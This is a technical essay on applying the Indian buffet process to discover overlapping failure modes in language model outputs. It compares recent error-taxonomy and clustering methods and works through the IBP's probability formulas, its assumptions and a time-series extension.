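# The Indian buffet process as a way to discover failure modes in language model outputs, and where its assumptions fail

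## Failures, failure modes and the table that links them

The Indian buffet process (IBP) is a probability distribution over tables of zeros and ones with a fixed number of rows and no upper limit on the number of columns. *Infinite Latent Feature Models and the Indian Buffet Process* (Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2005) introduced it for problems in which each object has several hidden features and the total number of features is unknown. The name comes from a metaphor in which customers (the rows) choose dishes (the columns) at an Indian restaurant. People who debug language models have a similar problem. They collect outputs that went wrong and want to know the recurring ways the model fails, how many there are, and which outputs share them.

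Three invented outputs illustrate the idea. A user twice gives a model a list of expenses and asks for the total in JSON, a structured format that software can read. The first output gives the wrong total, and in an ordinary sentence instead of JSON. The second gives the right total, but also in a sentence. The third answers a medical question and cites an article that does not exist.

| | Arithmetic slip | Format error | Invented citation |
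|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a failure, meaning one output that a person or program judged wrong or unacceptable. If the model works as an agent and carries out a task in many steps, each row is one whole run. Each column is a failure mode, a recurring way of failing that several outputs can share. The failure table, written Z, has a 1 wherever an output shows a mode. Two of the three columns contain a single 1, so we can't tell from three outputs whether those are recurring modes or accidents.

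A label, as distinct from a failure mode, is the category that a person or a judge (here, a language model that labels outputs) assigns to a failure. A judge might label output 1 "calculation error" and not mention the format. The label is then evidence of the calculation mode but not of the format mode.

The most familiar way to sort failures is a partition, which puts each failure in exactly one group. In a partition, grouping output 1 with output 2 hides the bad sum, and giving it its own group hides the formatting problem that both outputs share. One could add a combined group for "arithmetic and format", but 17 modes allow 2¹⁷, or 131,072, different combinations. A feature allocation avoids this by letting each failure belong to several groups, or to none. The table above is a feature allocation, and the IBP is a prior over tables of this kind.

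A prior is a probability distribution that describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and the posterior is the distribution that results from updating the prior on the data. The IBP mainly uses three standard distributions. The Bernoulli distribution describes a single yes-or-no event with a given probability, and it fills the cells. The beta distribution describes uncertainty about such a probability, so it spreads its weight between 0 and 1, and it governs how common each column is. The Poisson distribution describes a count with a known average and no fixed maximum, and it gives the number of new columns that each further row brings. *Spatially Dependent Indian Buffet Processes* (2024) briefly restates these three roles.

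For the format-error column, the updating starts from a flat beta prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every frequency from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each 1 in the column adds one to the first number and each 0 adds one to the second, so two 1s and one 0 give Beta(3, 2). This distribution has a mean of 0.6 and has 95% of its probability between about 0.19 and 0.93, so three outputs reveal very little about how common format errors are among this model's failures. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian methods to evaluations in which each output gets a binary score, such as harmful or not harmful.

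### Why a count of labels is not a count of modes

*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) separates four levels that discussions of model errors often confuse. Failure events are the errors that somebody observed. Taxonomy categories are the names researchers choose for groups of events. Latent modes are the clusters that the categories approximate, which nobody observes directly. Interventions are the engineering fixes. In the example, the three outputs are the events, and "calculation error" is a category. The latent mode might be a weakness in adding long columns of numbers, or something narrower. The intervention might be a Python interpreter that does the sum.

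Arbuzov and colleagues treat the categories as a "noisy proxy" for the modes and say that nobody has independently measured how faithful the proxy is. One difficulty is deciding how finely to divide the errors. They list arithmetic, units, counting, list manipulation and date arithmetic as five classes of mathematical error, but a single Python interpreter can address all of them, so they could count as five modes or one, depending on the purpose of the count. A taxonomy with 17 categories reflects the number of names its makers found convenient and doesn't establish that the model has 17 ways of failing.

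Judges also make mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models this by giving each item a hidden true state and treating the judge's repeated yes-or-no ratings as noisy measurements of it. In its benchmark study, the judge had to decide whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. In one setup, the smallest model wrongly accepted 78.6% of the bad answers. Its two error rates added up to 0.908, so it accepted about 87.8% of the good ones. If only one answer in ten were good, that judge would still accept about 80% of them all. Taking the majority vote over many ratings would not help, because the majority is wrong on most bad answers. Newer judges are hopefully much better, but the same arithmetic applies to any judge that attaches "format error" to outputs without one, which fills that column of the table with false 1s.

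### How researchers look for modes in 2026

Current methods differ in what determines the number of failure modes and in whether a failure can have more than one.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for nearly every step. In its ErrorMap method, a judge receives the question, the failed answer, a reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The judge lists what a correct answer needs, checks the failed answer against that list and names the first major error. A language model then reads these free-form names in batches of up to 500, groups them into categories and revises the categories as further batches arrive. The prompts specify at most 25 mutually exclusive categories. Finally, each error goes into the single category that fits best.

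The team ran this on a sample of about 7,000 failures from 83 models and 35 datasets. The result, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories. The most common, omission of a required element, accounts for 15.6% of the failures, and the top five together account for just over half. A second language model checked the individual diagnoses and accepted 91% of them on average.

This map is useful, but it can't be used to measure how often modes occur together. The judge would record Output 1 under whichever error it took to come first, probably the sum, and the format error would not be counted. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues justify the rule by noting that an early mistake tends to spoil the steps that follow. That is reasonable for a chain of reasoning, but much less so for a format error unrelated to the sum. They also report that the finished categories did not overlap, and suggest that the refinement procedure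 merges similar errors well. But the prompts demanded categories without overlap, so this result is weak evidence about the failures themselves. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations that error categories are "inherently soft" and that a single mistake may reflect several underlying issues.

The categories also shift somewhat from run to run. With a rephrased prompt and a larger sample, the new taxonomy matched the old one with 88% precision and 88% recall. With a smaller model and a smaller sample, recall fell to 52%, and the original category for misinterpreting specifications split into three categories, for misinterpreting the problem, the data and causes. The individual labels are even less stable. The team reworded the diagnosis prompt and compared 100 pairs of old and new labels by hand. In a quarter of the pairs, the two labels referred to different errors, and in another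 30% they differed in how specific they were.

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups failures with a clustering algorithm. The system, ProbeLLM, generates test questions through an adaptive search and collects the ones that the target model gets wrong. GPT-5.2 describes what went wrong in each case, and an embedding model turns the question and this description into a list of numbers, so that similar failures lie close together. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, then looks for dense regions and leaves points outside them unassigned, as noise. It needs a minimum cluster size but no preset number of clusters. Finally, a language model describes each cluster from its central and borderline members.

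The team tested 12 models with 500 simulated probes each. They found 19 clusters for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4 when they clustered that model's failures on existing benchmarks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found 11 compared with 2. Human reviewers found the clusters mostly coherent and well separated. However, HDBSCAN left between 32% and 51% of failures as noise in the five models for which the team reports this share. Some of those failures may be one-off accidents. Others may have two modes at once, since an output like the first one in the example becomes a single point that could land near either cluster or between them. Huang and colleagues formally define a failure mode as a subset of the failures, which allows modes to overlap, but HDBSCAN puts each failure into at most one cluster.

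The number of clusters also depends on the set-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 6 clusters when Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the questions and 11 when Llama 3.3 70B did. The questions and the error rate (31% and 56%) differed between the two runs, so the clustering itself is not at fault, but neither cluster count is a property of Gemini alone. The team also varied the clustering settings and tracked pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting. These pairs shared a cluster in an average of 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the target model. The team regards this as stable, but at the lower end a typical pair was separated in nearly half of the settings.

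Learned filters allow overlap more naturally. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) uses filters that are small Python functions. They inspect an output as the model writes it and flag it if it has already gone wrong. The paper's algorithm, PALLA, samples outputs and tests them with an external checker, such as a compiler. It groups the invalid outputs by reported error and has GPT-5.4-mini write filters for each group. It keeps a filter only if it catches invalid outputs and rarely flags valid ones. The tests covered five models and four domains: compiler code, molecules, TypeScript programs and summaries that must not leak private data.

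For Qwen2.5-1.5B writing TypeScript, PALLA learned 132 filters that caught 99.3% of the invalid outputs, and the three most active filters caught 75.2%. For Qwen2.5-7B writing compiler code, it learned 20 filters that caught 74.2%, and the top three caught 51.7%. PALLA has little to learn from when a model rarely fails. Gemma 3 12B produced only 25 invalid TypeScript samples out of 500, and the filters learned for it caught 4% of the errors.

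Several filters can match the same output. Running all 132 on one invalid program gives a row of 132 zeros and ones, which is very nearly a row of the failure table. However, PALLA learns its filters only after it has sorted the invalid outputs into separate groups, so the overlap appears only after a partition. The 132 filters also may not correspond to 132 different modes, because two filters may match two spellings of the same mistake.

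Another approach is to extract several features from the start. In an exploratory project on 100,000 chat transcripts from Google's Gemini, researchers split each transcript into user turns, model reasoning and responses, and had a language model list 10 to 20 notable features of each piece. They then embedded the features, clustered them and had a language model name the clusters. Because they clustered features instead of whole transcripts, one transcript can belong to many clusters, and the result is again a wide table of zeros and ones. Many clusters described recognizable behaviors, such as getting stuck in a loop. The researchers mostly failed to predict features of the reasoning and responses from features of the user's turns, and their successes were obvious, such as predicting web status codes in the reply from talk of programming interfaces. The project covered behavior in general,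 but the same procedure would work on a collection of failures.

*TRUE* (2026) goes further by testing combinations of failure modes experimentally. A language model compares failed solutions with reference solutions and writes candidate modes, and clustering merges the duplicates. The experiment then injects chosen modes into problems that the model had solved, removes them from problems that it had failed, and measures how correctness changes under different combinations, but the list of modes is already final when the experiment begins.

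### What the Indian buffet process would add

*Prognostics of Multisensor Systems with Unknown and Unlabeled Failure Modes* (2026) addresses an unknown number of failure modes in machines. The equipment's sensor records do not label the kind of breakdown, so the paper uses a Dirichlet process mixture, which leaves the number of groups open. The Dirichlet process gives each group a weight, and the weights sum to 1 because every breakdown belongs to exactly one group. The columns in the failure table above have frequencies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which sum to 4/3, a total that no partition can produce. The IBP can produce it because it gives each column its own frequency and does not require the frequencies to sum to a fixed total.

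| Approach | What determines the number of modes | Modes per failure |
|---|---|---|
| ErrorMap (Ashury-Tahan and colleagues) | A language model, up to a cap of 25 | One |
| ProbeLLM (Huang and colleagues) | Density of the embeddings and a minimum cluster size | One or none |
| Prefix filters (Kim and colleagues) | How many filters pass validation | Any number |
| Features listed for each transcript | The clustering of the listed features | Several |
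| Dirichlet process mixture | The data and the prior, with no upper limit | One |
| Indian buffet process | The data and the prior, with no upper limit | Any number, including none |

Methods other than the IBP can allow modes to overlap or leave the number of modes open, and to some extent can do both. However, the existing pipelines for language models do not provide a probability for the table as a whole. ErrorMap returns 17 categories and ProbeLLM returns 19 clusters, but neither gives a distribution over the other numbers that the same failures might support. A posterior under the IBP would assign a probability to each possible table. One could then calculate how probable it is that outputs 1 and 2 share a mode, or that a collection of failures contains more than ten modes.

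Other methods also report uncertainty. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a ranking of security risks against a large collection of reported incidents. Because raw counts would mislead, it corrects them with the classifier's measured precision and recall and reports a posterior for the true rate of each category. Nobody had measured the classifier's precision for "ai-harm", so there the analysis uses the flat Beta(1, 1) prior from the example above. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) also estimates how common each error category is, using at least five classifications of each error and separate terms for differences between errors and for noise in the labels. Both papers quantify how common the categories on a fixed list are, while the IBP would extend the uncertainty to the list itself.

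The IBP cannot be applied to text by itself. It needs an observation model, a rule that gives the probability of the words or labels in an output when certain modes are present. Somebody also has to look at the resulting columns and decide what, if anything, each one means. In their later review, Griffiths and Ghahramani describe the IBP as a distribution over sparse binary matrices, meaning tables that consist mostly of zeros. If real failures tend to have many modes at once, this prior will bias the inferred table toward too many zeros, at least until there are enough data to outweigh it.

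As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted the IBP to the failures of a language model. Large labeled collections of failures exist, but keeping only one category per failure, as ErrorAtlas does, removes the overlap that the IBP is meant to find. A fair test would need to use the original outputs or labels that allow several modes per failure.

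## How the Indian buffet process assigns modes to outputs

The IBP places no limit on the number of modes, but its derivation starts with a fixed number and then lets that number go to infinity. Griffiths and Ghahramani's 2011 review begins with N objects and K features, which here are N failed outputs and K failure modes. Each mode has a frequency, the probability that any given output shows it. The model draws each frequency independently from a Beta(α/K, 1) distribution. It then fills each cell in the mode's column with a separate Bernoulli draw, using the frequency as the probability of a 1, so a mode with a frequency of 0.2 has a 1 in about a fifth of the rows.

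The concentration α is a positive number that the analyst chooses or estimates from the data. Dividing it by K keeps the table sparse. Beta(α/K, 1) has a mean of α/(K + α), so each mode becomes rarer as K grows, and the expected number of modes per output, Kα/(K + α), stays below α. With α = 1, that number is 0.91 for ten modes and 0.999 for a thousand. With α = 1 and 100 modes, on average about 93 modes have frequencies below one in a thousand, and two or three have frequencies above 10%. Under a flat Beta(1, 1) prior, the average output would show half of all the modes, however many there were.

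Nobody observes the frequencies, so the next step averages over all their possible values and weights each value by its prior probability. Statisticians call this integrating out the frequencies. The beta and Bernoulli distributions fit together well enough that the average has an exact formula. A column with m ones and N − m zeros has probability

(α/K) · Γ(m + α/K) · Γ(N − m + 1) / Γ(N + 1 + α/K)

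Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers between the integers. For a whole number n, Γ(n) equals (n − 1)!. The probability of the whole table is the product of K such terms, one per column.

This formula depends only on the number of 1s in each column, so reordering the rows doesn't change its value. But the rows aren't independent unless we already know the frequency of each mode. If nine of the first ten outputs have a format error, format errors are probably frequent, so the eleventh output probably has one too.

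### Why the order of the columns must not count

The three-output example listed the arithmetic slip first, but the table would describe the same failures with the citation column first. Griffiths and Ghahramani therefore treat tables that differ only in column order as the same table. To put a table in standard form, they read each column from top to bottom as a binary number and sort the columns from largest to smallest, left to right. The format column is 110, the arithmetic column is 100 and the citation column is 001, so the format column moves to the front.

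There is also a technical reason. As K grows, the probability of any one arrangement shrinks toward zero, because there are more ways to place the three occupied columns among the empty ones. With α = 1, the probability of one particular arrangement of the example is about 3.5 in a million for K = 10 and about 3 in a billion for K = 100. But the number of arrangements grows from 720 to 970,200, so their total probability is 0.0025 for K = 10 and 0.0029 for K = 100, and it converges to a limit as K grows.

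### The probability of a table

When K is very large, the column formula gives a column with m ones a probability close to (α/K) · (m − 1)! (N − m)! / N!. It gives an empty column a probability close to 1 − αH_N/K, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is the Nth harmonic number.

Suppose that K₊ of the columns contain at least one 1. Each of them contributes a factor of 1/K, which makes (1/K) to the power K₊ in total. The number of ways to place them among K positions grows as K to the same power, so these two factors cancel. The empty columns, of which there are nearly K, contribute roughly (1 − αH_N/K)^K, and this tends to e^(−αH_N). The result is the probability that the IBP gives to a table:

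P(Z) = α^K₊ / (c₁! c₂! …) · e^(−αH_N) · ∏ₖ (mₖ − 1)! (N − mₖ)! / N!

The product at the end runs over the K₊ modes that appear, and mₖ is the number of outputs that show mode k. The first factor contributes one α for each of these modes. The c's in the denominator count identical columns. If two modes appear in exactly the same outputs, swapping their columns produces no new arrangement, and dividing by 2! corrects for that. The factor e^(−αH_N) is the probability that N outputs show no modes.

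The last factor equals 1 divided by m × C(N, m), where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m outputs out of N. Every set of m outputs therefore has the same weight, and the weights of all sets of size m add up to 1/m. With three outputs, a mode shared by two particular outputs gets 1/(2 × 3), or 1/6, and a mode that only one particular output shows gets 1/3.

For the example with α = 1, all three columns differ, so the c's have no effect. H₃ is 11/6, and e^(−11/6) is about 0.160. The columns contribute 1/3 for the arithmetic slip, 1/6 for the format error and 1/3 for the citation, which multiply to 1/54, so the table has a probability of about 0.003. Because infinitely many tables share the total probability of 1, this figure is informative mainly in comparison with other tables. The empty table has a probability of 0.160, and a table with a single mode shared by all three outputs has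 a probability of 0.053. The single-mode table is 18 times as probable as the example, but the text of the outputs can easily outweigh that difference.

Griffiths and Ghahramani give an equivalent description that avoids the limit. A column over three outputs can have seven patterns with at least one 1. Each pattern occurs a Poisson-distributed number of times, independently of the others. The mean is α/(m × C(N, m)) for a pattern with m ones over N outputs. For three outputs and α = 1, the means are as follows.

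| Outputs that show the mode | Number of patterns | Expected columns per pattern | Expected columns in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two | 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last column of the table adds up to 11/6, which is the harmonic number in the formula. The example has two modes in the first row, one in the second and none in the third.

### The buffet

The restaurant metaphor describes a way to generate the same tables one row at a time. Customers enter an Indian restaurant with infinitely many dishes, and the first customer takes a Poisson(α) number of them. Each later customer, the ith, takes each previously tried dish with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries a Poisson(α/i) number of new dishes. In a failure table, the customers are outputs and the dishes are failure modes, so output i shows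 an existing mode with probability m/i and adds a Poisson(α/i) number of new modes.

Teh, Görür and Ghahramani derive these rules from the finite model in *Stick-breaking Construction for the Indian Buffet Process*. If m of the first i − 1 outputs show a mode, output i shows it with probability (m + α/K)/(i + α/K), which tends to m/i as K grows. Each unused column has a probability of about α/(Ki), and there are nearly K of them. The number of successes in very many unlikely trials follows a Poisson distribution, so the number of new modes in output i does too, with mean α/i.

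In the example with α = 1, output 1 has two new modes, with probability 0.184. Output 2 lacks the arithmetic slip (probability 1/2), has the format error (1/2) and has no new modes (0.607), for a combined probability of 0.152. Output 3 lacks the arithmetic slip (2/3) and the format error (1/3) and has one new mode (0.239), for a combined probability of 0.053.

Multiplying these gives 0.0015, half of the earlier answer, because the product counts only one order of the columns. Output 1 has two new dishes, and output 2 could have repeated either the left one or the right one. Both cases describe the same failures, so we add their probabilities.

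Reading the outputs in reverse order checks the result. Output 3 comes first and introduces one new mode (0.368). Output 2 lacks the citation mode (1/2) and adds the format error (0.303). Output 1 lacks the citation mode (2/3), repeats the format error (1/3) and adds the arithmetic slip (0.239). The product is 0.003 and needs no further correction, since no output introduces two modes at once. The individual steps differ from before, but the table has the same probability in any order. This property is called exchangeability, and it is easy to miss in the buffet story because the first customer seems to have a special role.

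Adding a hundredth output does not change the distribution over tables for the first 99, so someone who collects more failures later can keep the same prior. Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2012) call this property consistency in *Cluster and Feature Modeling from Combinatorial Stochastic Processes*.

### How many modes to expect

The first output has a Poisson(α) number of modes by construction. The outputs are exchangeable, so every output's total follows the same distribution. For example, output 2 repeats each of output 1's modes with probability 1/2, which gives a Poisson(α/2) number of repeated modes. It also adds a Poisson(α/2) number of new modes, so its total is Poisson(α).

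The probability that an output has no modes is e^(−α), which is 37% for α = 1 and 5% for α = 3. In a failure table, an empty row is an output that failed in a way none of the columns describes. Restricted versions of the IBP can rule out such rows.

Output i adds α/i new modes on average, so N outputs show αH_N distinct modes on average. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution with that mean. For large N, H_N is close to ln N + 0.577, so the expected number of modes grows roughly as α ln N.

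| Outputs examined | Expected modes, α = 1 | Expected modes, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 29.4 |

Each tenfold increase in outputs adds about 2.3α modes on average, but the prior allows wide variation. With α = 3 and 1,000 outputs, any total from about 14 to 32 modes would be unsurprising.

The parameter α thus controls both the number of modes per output and the total number of modes. Griffiths and Ghahramani call this coupling undesirable, and a two-parameter version removes it. In the one-parameter formula, the terms containing α depend only on N and the total number of modes, K₊, so the value of α that makes a known table most probable is K₊/H_N, regardless of how many 1s the table contains. For example, if we took the 17 categories of ErrorAtlas as columns for its roughly 7,000 failures, the best value of α would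 be about 1.8, which implies an average of 1.8 modes per output, whereas ErrorAtlas records one.

The expected number of modes that appear in exactly m outputs is α/m, because there are C(N, m) patterns with m ones and each has an expected α/(m × C(N, m)) columns. *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws* (Broderick, Jordan and Pitman, 2011) gives an integral for this count in a wider family of models, which reduces to α/m for the IBP.

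This expression does not depend on N, except that m cannot exceed N. With α = 3, we should expect three modes that each appear in only one output, whether we examine 100 failures or 10,000. As the collection grows, existing singletons appear in a second output about as fast as new singletons arrive. If the number of singletons keeps growing, that is evidence against the prior, provided that the judge who labels the outputs isn't creating them.

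The α/m law also makes the word "sparse" more precise. With 1,000 outputs and α = 3, about half of the 22.5 expected modes occur in 23 outputs or fewer. About two occur in more than 500 outputs, and these account for half of all the 1s in the table. The IBP thus describes a model with many rare failure modes and a few that occur in most of its failures.

### The frequencies behind the table

The buffet scheme does not include the frequencies because its derivation averaged over them, but a theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that they are still implicit in it. Any exchangeable sequence that could continue forever behaves as if a hidden random quantity were drawn first and each item were then generated independently given that quantity. Thibaux and Jordan (2007), in *Hierarchical Beta Processes and the Indian Buffet Process*, identified the hidden quantity for the IBP as a beta process.

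A draw from the beta process is an infinite list of modes, each with its own frequency. Each output has each mode independently, with probability equal to that mode's frequency. The one-parameter IBP corresponds to a beta process in which the density of modes at frequency x is α/x, so the expected number of modes with frequencies between a and b is α ln(b/a). Broderick and colleagues call α the mass and use "concentration" for a second parameter, which equals 1 here.

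With α = 3, that gives about 6.9 modes with frequencies between 10% and 100%, the same number between 1% and 10%, the same again between 0.1% and 1%, and so on without end. The frequencies shrink fast enough that their sum has a mean of α, so each output shows a finite number of modes. The equal bands also explain the logarithmic growth. A hundred outputs mostly reveal modes with frequencies above 1%, and a thousand extend the range down to about 0.1%, which adds a band with as many modes as the one before.

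Teh and colleagues found a simple way to generate the frequencies in decreasing order. Their method starts with a stick of length 1, draws a random fraction from a Beta(α, 1) distribution, keeps that fraction of the stick and discards the rest. The length of the kept piece is the frequency of the most common mode. Breaking this piece in the same way gives the second frequency, and so on.

The proof uses the finite model, where one Beta(α/K, 1) draw falls below x with probability x^(α/K). The K draws are independent, so they all fall below x with probability (x^(α/K))^K = x^α. This is the distribution function of Beta(α, 1), so the largest frequency follows that distribution. The same argument applies to the other frequencies, which must lie below the largest.

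On average, each break keeps α/(α + 1) of the stick. For α = 1, the expected frequencies are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, reaching about one in a thousand for the tenth mode. For α = 3, they begin with 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42. Some fitting algorithms ignore the tail of this list once its frequencies become negligible. *A constructive definition of the beta process* (2016) gives a different version, which puts the modes into numbered groups and gives each mode its own stick. For a mode in group i, the procedure discards the first i − 1 pieces it breaks off and uses the ith as the frequency. The resulting list is not in order of size.

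We can also infer the modes' frequencies from the table. Teh and colleagues show that if a mode appears in m of N outputs, the posterior distribution of its frequency is Beta(m, N − m + 1). The mean is m/(N + 1), which is also the probability that the next customer at the buffet takes that dish. For the format error, the posterior is Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.5 and 95% of its probability between about 0.09 and 0.91. The flat prior gave Beta(3, 2) and a mean of 0.6. The IBP's estimate is lower because its prior assumes infinitely many modes, most of them rare, whereas the flat prior assumed that this mode existed and could have any frequency.

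The choice of prior matters less in a larger collection. If a mode appears in 12 of 500 outputs, its frequency has a posterior mean of 2.4% and probably lies between about 1% and 4%. Errors by the judge would widen that range.

The IBP also implies that modes discovered late are usually rare. Broderick and colleagues (2012) show that, before any later outputs are observed, the frequency of a mode first seen in output n follows a Beta(1, n) distribution. For a mode that appears in the first output, this distribution is flat, with a mean of 1/2. For one that first appears in the hundredth output, the mean is about 1%.

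### One table each: the Chinese restaurant process

The IBP takes its name and much of its mathematics from the Chinese restaurant process (CRP), which generates partitions. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (Gershman and Blei, 2011) describes a restaurant with infinitely many tables. The first customer sits at any table. The ith customer joins a table of m people with probability m/(i − 1 + α), or starts a new table with probability α/(i − 1 + α). Customers at the same table form one group in the partition.

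For α = 1 these probabilities are m/i and 1/i, which look exactly like those of the buffet, but a diner at the buffet makes many choices and a diner in the Chinese restaurant makes only one. Suppose outputs 1 and 2 share a group. In the Chinese restaurant, output 3 joins them with probability 2/3 or starts a new group with probability 1/3, and these add up to 1. At the buffet, output 3 shows the format error with probability 2/3 and the arithmetic slip with probability 1/3, and it may also add new modes. The same output can do all of these or none of them.

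The Dirichlet process, whose frequencies sum to 1, underlies the CRP as the beta process underlies the IBP. Teh and colleagues found that breaking a single stick can produce both sets of frequencies. The IBP construction keeps one piece at each break, and the lengths of these pieces are the IBP's frequencies, which can sum to any positive number. The discarded pieces together make up the whole stick, and their lengths are the frequencies of a Dirichlet process.

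Gershman and Blei note that the expected number of groups in the CRP also grows in proportion to α log N. New modes therefore appear slowly under both processes, and the choice between them should depend on whether failures overlap. A partition, in which every output shows exactly one mode, is one kind of feature allocation, so the IBP can produce one, but it has no particular tendency to do so. With α = 1 and three outputs, the probability of a partition is about 9%, and it falls as the collection grows. If a collection has exactly one mode per failure, the CRP is the better prior.

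### What the formula assumes

The rows are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the outputs does not change the table's probability. By de Finetti's theorem, all the outputs then share a single list of modes and frequencies, and given that list, each output is an independent draw from it. The prior therefore cannot represent a mode that becomes more common over time, a mode that is common in coding tasks and rare in medical ones, or a resemblance between two outputs that arises because they answer the same question.

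Given the frequencies, the columns are independent, so knowing that an output shows one mode doesn't change the probability that it shows another. If 20% of failures have a format error and 10% have an invented citation, 2% should have both. *A Dependent Feature Allocation Model Based on Random Fields* (2025) describes the wider class of models with this property, called feature-frequency models, in which a separate Bernoulli trial decides whether each item has each feature.

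Rows can be exchangeable without the columns being independent. In a simple special case of a counterexample from Broderick and colleagues' 2012 paper, half of all outputs show both modes A and B, and the other half show neither. Each output is an independent draw, so the rows are exchangeable. For two outputs, the probability that output 1 shows neither mode and output 2 shows both is 1/4, while the probability that one output shows only A and the other only B is zero. Each mode occurs once in both cases. The IBP formula uses only the column totals and the count of identical columns, so it cannot represent this difference.

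*Feature allocations, probability functions, and paintboxes* (2013) gives a general picture of exchangeable allocations. Each mode is a region of the interval from 0 to 1, each output is a random point in the interval, and the output has every mode whose region contains its point. In a partition, the regions never overlap. In general, they can overlap by any amount, but in a feature-frequency model the size of the overlap between two regions must equal the product of their sizes.

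The IBP therefore does not make a column more probable for resembling another. With 100 outputs, α = 1 and a mode that appears in ten outputs, adding a second mode in exactly the same ten multiplies the probability of the table by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If two modes always occur together, the prior strongly favors merging them into one column, and only evidence from the text of the outputs can justify keeping them separate.

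Before we know anything about the frequencies, the number of modes per output follows a Poisson distribution with mean α. Within one collection, the outputs all share the same frequencies, so their totals are sums of independent coin tosses, and the variance of such a sum is smaller than its mean. Averaging over the beta process gives an expected variance of α/2 between the rows of one table. The other half of the Poisson variance is variation between collections. With α = 3, a typical failure table should have about three modes per output with a variance of about 1.5. A collection in which most failures have one mode and a few have fifteen would be very unlikely. Changing the distribution of the frequencies would not help much, because the row totals cannot follow a power law in any model of this kind whose frequencies have a finite sum, as Broderick and colleagues prove in their 2011 paper.

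Finally, the number of distinct modes grows logarithmically. Its mean is αH_N, and the expected number of modes that appear in exactly m outputs is α/m for every m from 1 to N. A plot of distinct modes against failures examined, called the discovery curve, should therefore keep rising but flatten quickly. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 failures should add about 0.69α modes, the same as going from 100 to 200. If the model has a fixed set of ten modes, the curve will eventually level off, and if new modes keep arriving at a steady rate, it will rise much faster than logarithmically. Other versions of the IBP allow power-law growth or a finite total.

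## What is lost when outputs are not time series

The rows of an IBP table can be any kind of object, including recordings that last for minutes. *Joint Modeling of Multiple Time Series via the Beta Process* (Fox, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) applies the prior to recordings of people exercising. Its model, the beta-process autoregressive hidden Markov model (BP-AR-HMM), estimates which behaviors, such as jogging or squatting, several recordings share and when each behavior occurs. The record of an agent taking 50 steps to finish a task resembles these recordings, but a one-line answer does not, so anyone adapting the model needs to know which parts of it depend on time.

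### How the model describes a sequence

A hidden Markov model explains a sequence of observations through unobserved states, one per time step. Each state depends only on the previous state, and each observation depends on the current state. In the BP-AR-HMM the states are behaviors, and the model generates a collection of sequences as follows.

1. A beta process supplies the behaviors and their frequencies. Each behavior also has its own rule of motion.
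2. Each sequence draws its row of zeros and ones from these frequencies, just as an output does in the failure table.
3. Each sequence gets its own probabilities of switching between the behaviors in its row. It can never switch to a behavior that has a 0.
4. At every time step, the sequence stays in its current behavior or switches, according to these probabilities.
5. The current behavior's rule of motion generates the next observation from the previous ones.

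The switching probabilities come from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several probabilities that sum to 1. The distribution gives every available behavior a weight γ and adds a further weight κ to the current one. With three behaviors, γ = 1 and κ = 10, the expected probability of staying in the current behavior is 11/13. A behavior whose probability of staying is exactly 11/13 lasts 6.5 steps on average.

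The rule of motion is the autoregressive part, meaning that it predicts a sequence from its own past. In the simplest case it is

y_t = A_k y_{t−1} + e_t

where y_t is the list of measurements at time t, A_k is a matrix that belongs to behavior k, and e_t is random noise whose size and correlations also depend on k. Fox and colleagues also describe a simpler version, the BP-HMM, in which each observation depends only on the current behavior.

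Suppose there is a single measurement, and A is 0.8 for one behavior and −0.8 for another, with the same amount of noise. After a value of 1, the expected next value is 0.8 under the first behavior and −0.8 under the second. Over a long stretch, however, both produce the same bell curve of values around zero, so a single value can't be used to tell which behavior produced it. The two behaviors differ only in how each value relates to the one before it, and each consecutive pair multiplies the odds in favor of the right behavior by a typical factor of about 35.

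### The motion-capture experiment

The main test used six recordings from a public motion-capture database, three from each of two people. Each recording tracks 12 body measurements, mostly joint angles, averaged to ten time steps per second. Human annotators had labeled each step with one of 12 exercises. Some exercises occur in several recordings, and others, such as side bends, in only one.

Fox and colleagues compared the BP-AR-HMM with a Gaussian mixture model, which clusters the time steps without regard to their order, and with an ordinary hidden Markov model. They ran both on the raw measurements and on the changes from one step to the next. Both methods need a preset number of states, and the BP-AR-HMM labeled the steps more accurately than either at every number they tried. Its labels still disagreed with the human labels at nearly 20% of the time steps, even when the two sets of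 labels were matched to agree as often as possible.

The researchers attribute the advantage to the rows of the feature matrix. Given 12 states, the two rival methods assigned most behaviors to almost every recording, while the BP-AR-HMM recovered much of the true pattern of sharing. Their explanation is plausible, but none of the rival methods kept the beta process and dropped the autoregressive part, so the comparison doesn't show how much that part contributes to accuracy.

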